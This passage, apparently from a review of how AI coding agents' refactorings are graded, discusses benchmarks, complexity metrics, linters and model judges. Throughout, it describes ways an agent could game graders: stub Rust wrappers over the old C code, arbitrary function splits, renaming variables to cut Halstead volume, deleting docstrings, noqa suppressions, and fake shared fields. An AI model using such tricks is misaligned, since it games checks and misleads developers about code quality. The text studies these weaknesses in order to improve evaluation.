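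### Why a baseline scored above the best model on ProMax

Shi and colleagues reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.2 had the best ProMax score of the six models they tested, 41.2%. In October, Ebrahimi and colleagues reported 51.18% for the model behind RefactorForge before they trained it on refactoring. These percentages correspond to 70 and 87 of the 170 tasks, and neither paper mentions a change in scoring.

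The harness could account for a gap of this size. Shi and colleagues ran every model in two harnesses. In the minimal mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.2 solved 21.8% of the tasks and took about 25 steps per task. In OpenHands, which provides more tools, it solved 41.2% and took about 115 steps per task. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a third harness, OpenCode.

Another comparison makes it less likely that the baseline is simply the better model. When Ebrahimi and colleagues ran both models on RefactorBench, GPT-5.2 scored 62% and their baseline 43%. The baseline is ahead only when the comparison uses ProMax results from different papers. But the two benchmarks test different things, and the baseline may have been trained on some of the ProMax commits, which are public.

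The published results don't distinguish between these explanations. The most useful missing experiment would be to run GPT-5.2 and the baseline on ProMax in the same harness, with the same limits on steps and cost. Until someone does that, comparing 41.2% with 51.18% reveals little about either model. The comparison between the baseline and its retrained version is much better controlled, because Ebrahimi and colleagues ran both in OpenCode.

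### When the change is too large for a list of names

Checking a few names is not enough when an agent must move a whole repository to another language or framework. An agent asked to rewrite a C library in Rust could create the expected Rust functions and have each one call the old C code. The names would be right and the behavior unchanged, but the agent would not have rewritten the library.

In SWE Refactor Bench, Hong and colleagues use a three-stage grader. First, a model reads the old and new code and answers a list of questions about whether the migration happened. It answers each question three times, the majority answer counts, and it must cite evidence for each failure. The submission must satisfy every criterion. The grader then runs behavior tests, which compare the submission's output with answers recorded from the original program. The tests include 130,118 individual checks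 across the 20 tasks, and a submission must pass every check for its task.

In the last stage, six other agents each spend an hour looking for differences that the fixed tests missed. They can't reject a submission with an argument. They have to produce a test that passes on the original, fails on the new version and gives the same result three more times. If $s$ of the six find no difference, the score is

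$$
S=\mathbf{1}[\text{audit passed}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{all tests passed}]\cdot\left(0.4+0.6\,\frac{s}{6}\right).
$$

The first two factors are either 0 or 1, so a run that fails the audit or any test scores zero. Of the 520 runs, 88 passed both stages, and the agents then found a difference in 60 of them.

A submission still scores 0.4 if all six agents show that its behavior has changed. That is reasonable for ranking submissions, and Hong and colleagues accept a migration only if none of the six finds a change. But the same formula would give substantial reward for known bugs if it were used in training.

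The audit is also less certain than a syntax-tree check. Two software researchers independently judged 156 of the runs and agreed with the model on 140, or 89.7%. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter. Some of the audit's questions also come close to judging design. Five attempts to rewrite the C program cmark in Rust passed every behavior test and would have passed a check that only looked for Rust code. They failed the audit because they translated the C code almost line by line and kept its manual memory management.

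### Training on refactorings that a program can check

After their Code Health experiment produced modest results, Ebrahimi and colleagues built RefactorForge around seven edits that standard tools can perform and simple checks can verify: renaming a function, class, constant or attribute; moving a function; and removing an unused function or import.

RefactorForge uses PyCharm, a Python editor, to find each definition and its uses. For a rename, the language model GLM 5.3 proposes another name with the same meaning, and fixed rules reject invalid or unconventional names. For a move, RefactorForge chooses the module that uses the function most, if that module uses it at least twice and more often than the current module does. PyCharm then performs the rename or move, and Ruff, a linter, removes unused imports.

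The pipeline checks the structure of each reference solution and reruns every project test that passed on the original code. GLM 5.3 then writes a short instruction that doesn't name any files, and the pipeline derives a structural test from the reference solution. The pipeline keeps this test only if it fails before the refactoring and passes afterward. For a function rename, the test checks that the new name has replaced the old one in the right module and that the affected imports and uses have changed.

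The 5,704 tasks include 2,671 class renames and 1,899 function renames, but only 134 moves and 71 removals. GLM 5.3 also served as the teacher, attempting each task in OpenCode without seeing the reference solution or the grading tests. A run had to pass both the structural test and the project's tests to be eligible for training. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept 4,572 runs containing 72.5 million tokens, equal to 0.46% of the coding data in their own model's previous round of training.

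| Benchmark, run in OpenCode | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| RefactorBench, brief instructions | 43.00% | 61.00% |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 51.18% | 58.24% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug reports | 62.00% | 66.97% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, longer fixes and features | 48.97% | 50.20% |
| NL2Repo-Bench, new repositories | 27.96% | 25.12% |

Each score is an average of three runs. Of the first four changes, only the one on RefactorBench was statistically significant in a test comparing each model's best run. RefactorBench is also the benchmark closest to the training data, with Python tasks, similar brief instructions and structural checks. The improvement shows that the model completes requested edits more often, but not that it preserves behavior more often, because the score doesn't depend on running the refactored programs.

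The ProMax gain amounts to 12 more tasks out of 170. This is encouraging because ProMax covers seven languages and the training data covered only Python, but the gain could partly be chance. On the two bug-fixing and feature benchmarks, the trained model scored 1.23 to 7.10 percentage points higher across the four harnesses that Ebrahimi and colleagues tried. The largest gain occurred outside OpenCode, the training harness, so the model had learned more than how to use that harness. On building new repositories, the model gained two to three points in Claude Code and OpenHands but lost about three in the other two harnesses.

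It is less clear that refactoring was the cause. The model learned from 4,572 successful runs by a strong teacher, and those runs also demonstrated how to search a repository, edit files and recover from mistakes. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on the same number of the teacher's bug-fixing runs. If such a model improved as much, the benefit would come from imitating a better agent rather than from the refactoring tasks in particular.

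The evidence on code quality is thin. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared 111 pairs of patches, each pair containing the model's solutions to the same issue before and after training. An automatic tool found 58 newly introduced code smells in the earlier patches and 54 in the later ones. The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory and report no significance test for the difference. The patches also came from bug fixes and new features, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model's refactorings improved anything.

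The training tasks couldn't directly teach a model which refactorings improve code. Nearly all are renames, and each new name is supposed to mean the same as the old one. A model might learn to change `register` to `enroll` in every file that uses it, which is useful practice in making a complete and safe edit, but the reward would be the same for changing `enroll` back to `register`. Destinations for moved functions are chosen by counting uses, and Ebrahimi and colleagues say that these may not be the best places.

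Success on Introduce Parameter Object, the kind of refactoring in the `gunzip` task, rose from 0% to 75%, although the training data contained no examples of it. The benchmark's 100 tasks cover 13 categories, so the increase may reflect only a few tasks. The model solved no Extract Class tasks, which involve splitting one class into two, before or after training, and RefactorForge contains none. A program could check that an agent moved a prescribed set of methods into a new class, but someone first has to decide which methods belong together.

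## What do complexity metrics and linters measure?

When nobody has decided in advance which methods belong together, a grader can't check for a prescribed edit. The easiest alternative is to compute a score from the code before and after the change and reward any improvement. Many such scores exist. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) cites a review that found almost 300 metrics in research papers from 2010 to 2015. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* comes from CodeScene, a company that sells a score of this kind.

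### Cyclomatic complexity

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It is the number of linearly independent paths through a function, meaning a basic set of routes that combine to give all the others. A tool doesn't have to trace the paths. It counts the decision points $d$, such as `if` and `while`, and adds one:

$$
CC = 1 + d
$$

Many teams limit cyclomatic complexity to 10 per function. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues measured 17.6 million Java methods in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (2015) and found 97% of them under that limit. About 65% contained no decisions, so an agent can't lower the score of most methods.

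Tools differ in what they count as a decision. Some count the word `or`, because Python evaluates the right side only if the left side is false. In the email example, if the tool ignores `or`, `register` and `invite` each score 2 before the merge. Afterward `clean_email` scores 2 and the other two functions score 1 each, so the total stays at 4. If the tool counts `or`, the total falls from 6 to 5. A grader that rewards a lower total would therefore give credit for this refactoring only if the tool counts `or`.

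How a grader combines the scores of several functions matters even more. Suppose a function that processes an order has 12 decision points. An agent splits it after every fourth one into `part_1`, `part_2` and `part_3`, and leaves a caller that runs them in order.

| Cyclomatic complexity | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of functions | 1 | 4 |
| Highest score | 13 | 5 |
| Mean score | 13 | 4 |
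| Sum of scores | 13 | 16 |

Each helper has four decisions and scores 5, while the caller has none and scores 1. The sum rises by 3 because every new function adds 1, whatever it contains. A reward based on the highest score or the mean would favor this edit, and a reward based on the sum would penalize it. All four rows would be the same if the agent had split the function into three sensible units, such as checking the order, calculating the price and arranging delivery.

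It's also unclear what the sum describes. Cyclomatic complexity is a property of one function's control flow, and Landman and colleagues point out that there is no combined control flow for a sum to reflect. Using the sum as a reward would discourage agents from extracting any function unless the extraction also removed repeated decisions.

### Cognitive complexity

A long list of simple cases can have the same cyclomatic complexity as a set of nested loops, although most people find the nested loops harder to follow. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* presents an alternative from Sonar, the company behind the code analyzer SonarQube. The paper compares two Java methods that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One uses a `switch` statement to turn a number into a word, and the other adds up prime numbers with two nested loops.

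Cognitive complexity adds 1 for each structure that interrupts reading from top to bottom, such as a loop, a condition or a jump to a label. A loop or condition adds 1 more for each level of nesting around it. A whole `switch` counts once, however many cases it has, so the number-to-word method scores 1. The prime method scores 7, made up of 1 for the outer loop, 2 for the inner loop, 3 for the condition inside it and 1 for a jump back to the outer loop.

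An agent could improve the prime method by moving the inner loop into a helper:

```java
int sumOfPrimes(int max) {
  int total = 0;
  for (int i = 1; i <= max; ++i) {   // +1
    if (isPrime(i)) total += i;      // +2
  }
  return total;
}

boolean isPrime(int i) {
  for (int j = 2; j < i; ++j) {      // +1
    if (i % j == 0) return false;    // +2
  }
  return true;
}
```

Now each method scores 3, and the total has dropped from 7 to 6. Most programmers would welcome this edit, so here a lower score coincides with better design. But the score would be the same if the helper had an uninformative name like `step2`. The nesting count restarts at zero in every new function, so moving nested code into one usually lowers the score, wherever the agent splits the code. The score also doesn't measure correctness. Campbell's original method wrongly counts 1 as a prime, and the refactored version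 preserves that mistake.

Campbell writes that people will try to improve whatever Sonar measures, and that Sonar chose the counting rules to encourage good habits. The penalty for nesting probably helps, but an agent can still choose arbitrary boundaries for its helper functions, because none of the rules depends on what a helper is for.

### Halstead volume and the maintainability index

Halstead volume ignores control flow and counts symbols. Operators are symbols such as `=` and `+`, and operands are names and values. If $N$ is the total number of operators and operands and $n$ is the number of different ones, the volume is

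$$
V = N\log_2 n .
$$

Take these two lines:

```python
subtotal = price * quantity
total = subtotal + shipping
```

They contain 10 symbols, 8 of them different, so the volume is $10\log_2 8=30$. An agent can reduce it by reusing one name for everything:

```python
price = price * quantity
price = price + shipping
```

The code still has 10 symbols, but only 6 different ones, so the volume falls to about 26. But the code is harder to read, because `price` now holds three different amounts at different times.

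The maintainability index combines Halstead volume, cyclomatic complexity and the number of lines. Oman and Hagemeister proposed it in 1992, after fitting its constants to projects at Hewlett-Packard. Borg and colleagues give the version that Microsoft added to its Visual Studio editor in 2011:

$$
MI=\max\left(0,\ \frac{100}{171}\bigl(171-5.2\ln V-0.23\,CC-16.2\ln L\bigr)\right)
$$

Here $L$ is the number of lines, and a higher score is better. Visual Studio marks scores of 20 or more green, 10 to 19 yellow, and anything lower red.

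In this formula, halving the number of lines adds about 6.6 points, as much as removing 49 decisions. An agent can exploit this by deleting documentation. Python stores a function's description as a string, not as a comment, so some tools count its lines as code. With those tools, deleting a 20-line description from a 40-line function adds about 6.6 points without changing how the function works. The original 1992 index also included the share of comments in the code, which reduced the incentive to delete comments but rewarded adding useless ones.

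Code size can strongly influence such a score. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected functions from open-source projects and had language models write new versions from the functions' descriptions, giving 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. The models' functions had about half the lines, half the cyclomatic complexity and between a third and half of the Halstead volume. Each of those differences raises the maintainability index. Yet a security analyzer found more problems, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java code than in the human code, while in C the human code had more high-severity findings. Once Improta and colleagues controlled for size, the complexity metrics did little to distinguish the models' functions from the human ones.

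Measures can disagree even when they are calculated from some of the same properties of the code. Kadam's review describes an experiment with a system called MaintainCoder in which the maintainability index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions.

### Coupling, cohesion and duplication

Coupling is the degree to which one piece of code depends on others. Fan-out, a simple measure of coupling, counts the calls a function makes. Suppose `checkout` calls five functions. An agent moves two of the calls into `step_a` and three into `step_b`, and has `checkout` call these two functions instead. The highest fan-out drops from 5 to 3, but the same five calls still happen, and a reader has to open two more functions to find them.

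Some coupling is useful, as when `register` and `invite` both depend on `clean_email`. Fan-out counts a dependency like this the same way as one that makes the code harder to change.

Coupling metrics also overlap with complexity metrics. Response for class counts the methods that can run when other code calls a class, including methods in other classes. *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) found a correlation of 0.79 between this count and cyclomatic complexity across 862,517 Java classes. A class with more methods tends to score higher on both, so a grader that combines them partly counts the number of methods twice.

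Cohesion is how closely the parts of a class belong together. A common measure looks at the fields, the pieces of data that an object stores. If $P$ pairs of methods share no field and $Q$ pairs share at least one, then the lack of cohesion is

$$
LCOM=\max(P-Q,\,0).
$$

In a class with four methods, two might use only a customer's email address and the other two only an invoice, so the class probably does two unrelated jobs. Of its six pairs of methods, four share no field and two share one, which gives a score of 2. If an agent adds a `config` field and has every method read it, all six pairs share a field. The score then falls to 0, the best possible result, even though the class still does two unrelated jobs.

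Duplication detectors look for repeated stretches of code. The simplest compare text, so they can miss a copy in which `email` has been changed to `addr`. Better ones ignore names and compare the sequence of symbols. Most also ignore short matches, because nearly all programs repeat short fragments. An agent can therefore hide a long copy by inserting a pointless line in the middle, which splits it into two shorter matches. These detectors miss functions that do the same job in different ways. They also flag code that is alike only by coincidence and should stay separate.

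### Linters and smell detectors

A linter, also called a static analyzer, checks code against a set of rules without running it and reports violations. The rules might forbid unused imports or require each function to have a description and declare its input types. A grader can count the warnings before and after an edit.

This version of the start of `invite` satisfies several such rules:

```python
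from typing import Any

def invite(email: Any, team: Any) -> Any:  # noqa: ANN401
    """Invite."""
```

`Any` means that a value can have any type, so the annotations contain no information. Ruff has a separate rule against `Any`, and the comment at the end of the line turns that rule off for the line. The description repeats the function's name. An agent that adds all this can remove several warnings without helping anyone who reads or changes the function.

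A grader can handle suppression comments by running Ruff with an option that ignores them, or by counting each new one as a violation. Empty annotations such as `Any` are harder to handle because they are sometimes correct. Banning `Any` everywhere would push agents toward precise types that are wrong.

Warnings are also difficult to weigh. SonarQube assigns each violation an estimated repair time and adds these up for each file. It then divides the total by the estimated time needed to write the file, assuming 0.06 working days (about half an hour) per line. The resulting percentage determines a grade from A (up to 5%) to E (over 50%).

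Borg and colleagues describe a small Java file that SonarQube gave a D, although human experts considered it maintainable. The file has five lines of code and three violations, one of which is an empty constructor. SonarQube estimates that repairs would take 35 minutes, or 23% of the estimated time to write the file, which results in the D. Spreading the same code over ten lines would halve the percentage and raise the grade to C without fixing any of the violations. Another file in their study has 31 violations, many about naming and the order of keywords. SonarQube ranked it the least maintainable of the 304 files they analyzed, but the experts had no serious objection to it.

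Different analyzers can also give very different counts for the same code. Kadam cites a comparison of two security tools on model-written programs, in which Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of them and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. Switching a grader from one tool to the other would change the reward considerably, even if the code stayed the same.

Smell detectors flag larger patterns than most linter rules do, such as very long functions or classes that do too many jobs. These patterns are usually closer to what a reviewer would object to, but most detectors still need a cutoff. If the limit for a function is 60 lines, shortening one from 61 to 59 removes the smell, while shortening another from 300 to 100 may not improve the score.

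Ebrahimi and colleagues used CodeScene's Code Health in their experiment. For Java, it checks for 25 smells, including duplicated code and overly large functions and classes, and lowers a file's score when it finds them. A file that scores 9 or more out of 10 counts as healthy, and one below 4 triggers an alert. CodeScene's founder, Adam Tornhill, said on a Thoughtworks podcast that any single metric can be gamed, so the company combined 25 that research had linked to code being harder to understand.

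### How much of this is size?

Long functions tend to contain more decisions, symbols and calls, so many of these metrics may measure little more than line count. To test this for cyclomatic complexity, Landman and colleagues calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in complexity that a straight-line relationship with line count accounts for. It was 0.40 for their Java methods and, according to their later *Corrigendum* (2017), 0.43 for 6.3 million C functions. Line count therefore leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

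Length and complexity overlap least in the longest methods, where refactoring matters most. Among the longest 1% of Java methods, those with at least 77 lines, the $R^2$ between length and complexity was only 0.21. Two methods of that length can have very different numbers of decisions, so complexity gives a grader information that length doesn't.

Adding up the scores hides this difference. Landman and colleagues found that complexity correlated more strongly with lines of code for whole files than for single functions, and they cite a study of entire systems where the correlation was close to 1. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found an $R^2$ of 0.93 in one long-established library, which had about one decision for every four executable lines. Rewarding an agent for lowering a repository's total complexity would therefore be close to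 rewarding it for deleting code.

Dividing a metric by the number of lines doesn't properly correct for a function's length. *Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) explains why using cyclomatic complexity, which starts at 1 even for a function with no decisions. A three-line function that adds two numbers has a complexity of 33 per 100 lines, while a 100-line function with 12 decisions has only 13. The adjusted metric makes the trivial function look worse, and an agent could improve its score by adding lines.

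Ignoring size can also make a design rule look more effective than it is. Chowdhury and colleagues reexamined an experiment in which developers read code faster when it followed certain rules, such as limits on nesting. The snippets that broke the rules were much longer, so length alone may explain the extra reading time.

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compared predictions from size alone with predictions from size plus another metric. In data on 733,577 Java methods from 47 projects, adding the other metrics improved predictions of how much developers would later change a method, which is evidence that size is not the only useful metric. The benefit varied, and nesting depth was more informative for small methods than for large ones because it varies little among long methods.

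### Do the scores match human judgment?

The best independent evidence on cognitive complexity comes from Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*. They gathered data from ten earlier experiments, none designed to test cognitive complexity, in which people tried to understand short pieces of code. The data covered 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. They calculated each snippet's cognitive complexity score and combined the correlations between the scores and measures of understanding across experiments.

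| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Snippets | Average correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time needed to understand the code | 9 | 327 | 0.54 |
| Ratings of how understandable it was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 |
| Correct answers about the code | 6 | 269 | −0.13 |

On average, people spent longer on code with a higher score and rated it as less understandable. They gave only slightly fewer correct answers, perhaps because they made up for the difficulty by reading more carefully. The results varied widely across experiments, with the correlation for time ranging from −0.03 to 0.94. Longer snippets probably also take longer to read, so length may account for some of the average correlation of 0.54 for time.

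Older metrics have done worse in this kind of test. In a study summarized by Muñoz Barón and colleagues, Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures of code, documentation and developers' experience. Only one measure correlated with comprehension time, at 0.11, and the strongest correlation with people's ratings was −0.13. A later analysis of the same data found that combinations of code features had a small but significant relationship with understandability.

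Borg and colleagues compared several scores with expert ratings of whole files. Their study is useful but not independent, because Tornhill founded CodeScene, Borg leads its research and Ezzouhri was an intern there. The ratings came from an earlier project by other researchers, in which 70 professional developers assessed Java code. Borg and colleagues used 304 files from five open-source programs. At least three experts had rated each file on a four-point scale, and the majority considered 78% of the files maintainable.

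The table shows how well each approach separated the maintainable files from the rest. It reports AUC, the chance that an approach ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen file from the other group. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Approach | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Machine-learning model trained on these ratings | 0.97 |
| Code Health | 0.95 |
| Number of lines | 0.95 |
| Microsoft's maintainability index | 0.89 |
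| SonarQube's total repair time | 0.86 |
| Average individual expert | 0.83 |
| SonarQube's repair time relative to file size | 0.60 |

Code Health did very well, but so did counting lines, a much simpler measure. Code Health was slightly better at labeling files as hard to maintain. It found 77% of them, and 89% of the files it flagged were correctly labeled. A limit of 275 lines found 71%, and 87% of its flags were correct. The main practical advantage of Code Health is that it also lists the smells it found, whereas a line count doesn't show a developer how to divide a long file.

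The experts disagreed substantially on 17% of the files, and an individual expert matched the consensus about 70% of the time. A score can therefore beat the "average expert" by matching the consensus more consistently, even if it captures much less information about the code than any of the experts had.

Both of these studies compared different pieces of code, some far longer or more tangled than others, and neither tested a refactoring. A grader has to compare two versions of the same code, which often do the same thing and have nearly the same length. A score could correctly rate a 2,000-line file below a 100-line file without showing whether the agent split the long file in the right places. Long files have also usually grown in ways that make them hard to work with, such as through years of hurried additions, and splitting one at an arbitrary line makes it shorter without fixing those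 problems.

### Why graders use them anyway

A program can compute most of these metrics in seconds. Borg and colleagues note that Code Health, SonarQube and the maintainability index give the same result every time they analyze the same code. If an agent's developers dispute a score, they can rerun the tool and see which function or rule caused it. Metrics are also good at finding extreme cases. Few reviewers would object if a grader flagged a new function with 40 decisions.

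A grader that treats every reduction in complexity as an improvement can reward broken code. On the Thoughtworks podcast, Rebecca Parsons described an analysis of programs that job applicants had submitted for a small set of problems. For each problem, programs below some level of complexity were wrong, because a correct solution had to handle a certain number of cases. An agent that keeps lowering the complexity of working code will eventually remove something the code needs. Good tests will catch this, but if a case has no test, the agent can remove it and raise its score.

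Composite scores make cheating harder. Go back to the order-processing function with 12 decisions, and suppose it uses nine local variables. After an arbitrary split, each helper needs many of those variables as inputs. A grader that looks only at the highest complexity would reward the split, but a composite that also penalizes long lists of inputs might not. The agent would need a second trick, such as putting all the variables into one dictionary:

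```python
def process(order):
    ctx = {"order": order}
    part_1(ctx)
    part_2(ctx)
    part_3(ctx)
    return ctx["result"]
```

Each helper now has one input and four decisions, and no code is duplicated. Yet a programmer who wants to change `part_2` has to read all three helpers to learn which values it receives and which later steps depend on its results. A composite could add a rule against passing dictionaries between functions, but many good programs pass them. To tell good uses from bad ones, a grader has to consider what the helpers do and why the data moves between them.

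## How well do rubrics and model judges assess design?

A programmer reading the order-processing code above can see that the three helpers depend on one another through a shared dictionary. A language model can read the code too, so some builders add a model judge to their graders. SmellBench, for example, includes a model-graded score. How far to trust a judge depends heavily on the question. Anyone can check whether `invite` calls `clean_email`, but experienced programmers often disagree about whether code is better organized.

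### How a judgment becomes a number

A rubric replaces the general question with specific criteria. For the email task, an expert might write three:

- `register` and `invite` use the same function to check an address.
- Neither contains its own copy of the check.
- The error message stays the same.

A judge marks each criterion yes or no. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the submission meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $m$ criteria, a grader can reward the share that the submission meets, or it can require all of them:

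$$
S_{\text{share}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i
\qquad\qquad
S_{\text{all}}=\prod_{i=1}^{m}c_i
$$

The choice of scoring rule matters for refactoring because the original code already meets some criteria. A patch that changes nothing keeps the error message, so it scores 1/3 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

In an open judgment, the judge works without a list of criteria. It might rate a submission's maintainability from 1 to 10 or pick the better of two submissions. A grader can turn pairwise choices into scores by counting wins. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task and the judge compares every pair, an attempt that wins five of its seven comparisons scores 5/7. This takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the grader shows each pair in both orders. Rating each attempt separately takes only eight calls to the judge, but the judge may give most attempts the same rating.

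A reward model gives a score directly, without writing out an answer. Its developers collect pairs of responses for which people have said which they prefer, and commonly train the model so that the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ predict those choices:

$$
P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}
$$

A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would choose A. Reward models are usually fast, which suits training, but their scores come without explanations. They also learn whatever influenced people's choices, whether or not it relates to maintainability.

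### A rubric for each of 70 tasks

Scale AI, a company that produces training data and benchmarks, wrote a separate rubric for each of the 70 refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas*. The tasks come from 10 open-source repositories in six languages.

| Type of refactoring | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---:|---|
| Decomposition | 29 | Split long functions and separate code that does unrelated jobs |
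| Interface evolution | 20 | Change a public interface and update everything that uses it |
| Extraction | 14 | Move duplicated or local code into a shared module |
| Relocation | 7 | Move code to a more suitable place or split a large file |

The reference solutions each change between 35 and 2,073 lines. Engineers based them on merged pull requests, so a maintainer had accepted a version of each change.

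One task comes from SimpleLogin, a service that lets people hide their email address behind an alias. The steps for deleting a user's custom domain sit inside a controller, the part of the program that handles a web request. The agent has to move these steps into a separate function, have the controller call it, and keep the behavior the same. Scale AI has published some of the criteria:

| Category | Criteria |
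|---|---|
| Code maintainability | The agent creates `delete_custom_domain` in `app/custom_domain_utils.py`; the controller calls it; the function marks the domain as awaiting deletion; the function schedules the deletion job |
| Artifact cleanup | The agent removes four imports that the controller no longer needs |
| Anti-patterns, which count against the agent | The agent deletes the feature instead of moving it; the agent changes the name of the job or the key for the data it receives |

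The grader first runs the task's tests, which average 18 per task. No existing test may go from passing to failing, and hidden tests for any new interface must pass. An agent that edits a test file fails automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 then marks the submission against the task's criteria, of which there are about 17. A submission succeeds only if it passes the tests and meets every mandatory criterion. A fourth category, which covers comments and documentation, doesn't affect the result.

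To compare models fairly, Scale AI ran several in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. Each model passed the tests on 65% to 75% of its submissions, so the tests barely separated the models. The share of submissions that met every mandatory criterion ranged from under 35% for the weaker models to about 55% for the strongest. The paper gives the test range as 60–80%, but the pattern is the same.

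In June 2026, the best system was Claude Fable 5 in the Claude Code harness, which solved 54.76% of tasks, plus or minus 6.76 percentage points. The margin of error is wide because there are only 70 tasks, even though each system attempts them three times. Six systems shared first place, with scores as low as 42.38%, so the leaderboard can't reliably rank the top models. It does show clear progress over a longer period, with Anthropic's Opus models rising from under 20% to 45% in eight months on a sample of 30 tasks.

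Most rubric failures were incomplete refactorings. Agents often moved code into a shared module but left the original copy, or connected the new module to only some of the code that should use it. They also left unused imports. In one task from k6, a load-testing tool, the agent had to replace the methods `SetMain` and `RunMain` with a single method that reuses its earlier result when called again with the same source. Opus 4.7 did this and deleted the old code. Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but kept the two old ones, and a hidden test caught the new method rerunning the source on every call.

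So differences in the models' rubric scores mostly reflect how thoroughly they finish the job. The scores give less information about whether an agent could have decided for itself that the email check belonged in a shared function.

### The expert has already chosen the design

The judge in *SWE Atlas* receives the instruction, the agent's changes and one criterion. It is instructed to decide only whether the changes match the criterion's description, without making a "quality judgement about the patch" or considering whether the criterion is desirable.

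The rubric for another k6 task shows how much the expert decides in advance. The agent must move the code that collects and sends data about web requests into its own package, and the instruction lists eight interfaces, types and functions that the package must contain. Of the 18 mandatory criteria, 14 cover the requested changes, two cover the removal of old code, and two penalize compilation errors and edits to test files. None requires the judge to consider whether a separate package was a good idea.

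A program could check many of these criteria, and a compiler would detect compilation errors more reliably than a language model would. One of the 14 criteria for the requested changes concerns behavior rather than structure, because it requires the agent to raise a timeout to 10 seconds.

A model judge is more useful when correct solutions can look different. For example, given the criterion "the class stores the data and the maximum size", a judge could accept the data class that RefactorBench's syntax-tree test rejects. The instructions for the SWE Atlas judge also say that a location after "such as" is only an example, so a submission still passes if a criterion suggests `pkg/writers/buffer/` and the agent puts the shared code in `pkg/util/bufpool/`.

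Rubric writers have to account for this, however. The SimpleLogin criterion gives an exact function name and file, but the published instruction mentions neither, so an agent that never received those details would fail if it chose another sensible name. Overall, 64% of the refactoring instructions include an explicit interface. The SimpleLogin instruction also calls for "the minimal changes", and an agent that takes this literally might leave the four unused imports alone.

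To remove unfair criteria before they are used, Scale AI has three experts audit every task and drops any criterion that at least two of them call invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The accepted solutions suggest that agents keep some freedom. Of all the distinct lines added in successful submissions or the reference solutions, 51% appeared in both for Opus 4.6 and 35% for GPT-5.4. Some overlap is unavoidable when both solutions have to use the same names.

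A rubric of this kind therefore specifies part of what counts as good quality. That makes the grade much easier to defend, because a developer can see which criterion a submission failed. But building each task takes a lot of expert time. An engineer must learn the repository and then write the instruction, the reference solution, the tests and the criteria. A separate team reviews the result before the three-person audit. RefactorForge, by contrast, generated thousands of simpler tasks without an expert writing any of them.

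### Small grading errors add up

Scale AI compared the judge's marks with human marks on 200 criteria. It reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.88, GPT-5 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78. If yes and no marks are equally common, a kappa of 0.88 means that the judge and the person agree on about 94% of criteria.

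This is good agreement, but a submission has to meet every mandatory criterion, and each one is another chance for a mistake. The k6 task has 18 mandatory criteria. If the judge had an independent 6% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, a perfect solution would pass only 33% of the time ($0.94^{18}\approx0.33$). The strongest models met every mandatory criterion in about 55% of their attempts, so the true rate of wrongful rejections is probably lower, or the mistakes are concentrated in a few ambiguous criteria. But even at 1%, about one perfect solution in six would fail.

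Running the same judge several times doesn't do much to reveal its mistakes. When Scale AI had Opus 4.5 grade 510 criteria five times, it gave the same mark every time on 99.2% of them. Those criteria came from question-answering tasks about a codebase, but if the result holds for refactoring, most of the judge's mistakes will recur on every run. A second judge from another company is more likely to reveal them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded 1,306 criteria, agreement between each pair, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. Scale AI recommends comparing scores only when the same version of the same judge produced them.

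### Can a judge predict which code developers prefer?

Without a rubric, a judge has to apply its own criteria. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges make the same choices as developers. It used about 500 examples from each of three settings: an editor offering a developer two ways to complete a piece of code, a developer selecting code and asking for an edit, and programming questions in a chat. Each example contained two responses from different models and a record of which one the developer chose.

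The researchers showed each pair to the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judge figures in this table leave out pairs on which its two verdicts differed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Setting | Best judge | Better of two reward models | Majority of human annotators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
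| Programming chat | 67.4% | 53.4% | 70.0% |

Requested edits are the closest of the three to refactoring, and the best judge did only six points better on them than a coin toss. Models trained specifically as judges didn't consistently beat general ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two reward models did even worse, but they have only about 0.4 and 2 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about what a large reward model could learn from developers' choices about code.

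Atla Selene 1, the judge whose chat result looks close to human performance, had an overall accuracy of only 24.4%. An accuracy that far below 50% makes sense only if the researchers counted it as a mistake when the judge changed its answer after the order of a pair was swapped. If so, the judge gave the same answer in both orders for only about 36% of the pairs. A grader that showed the judge each pair once would have had no sign that the order had decided many of the answers.

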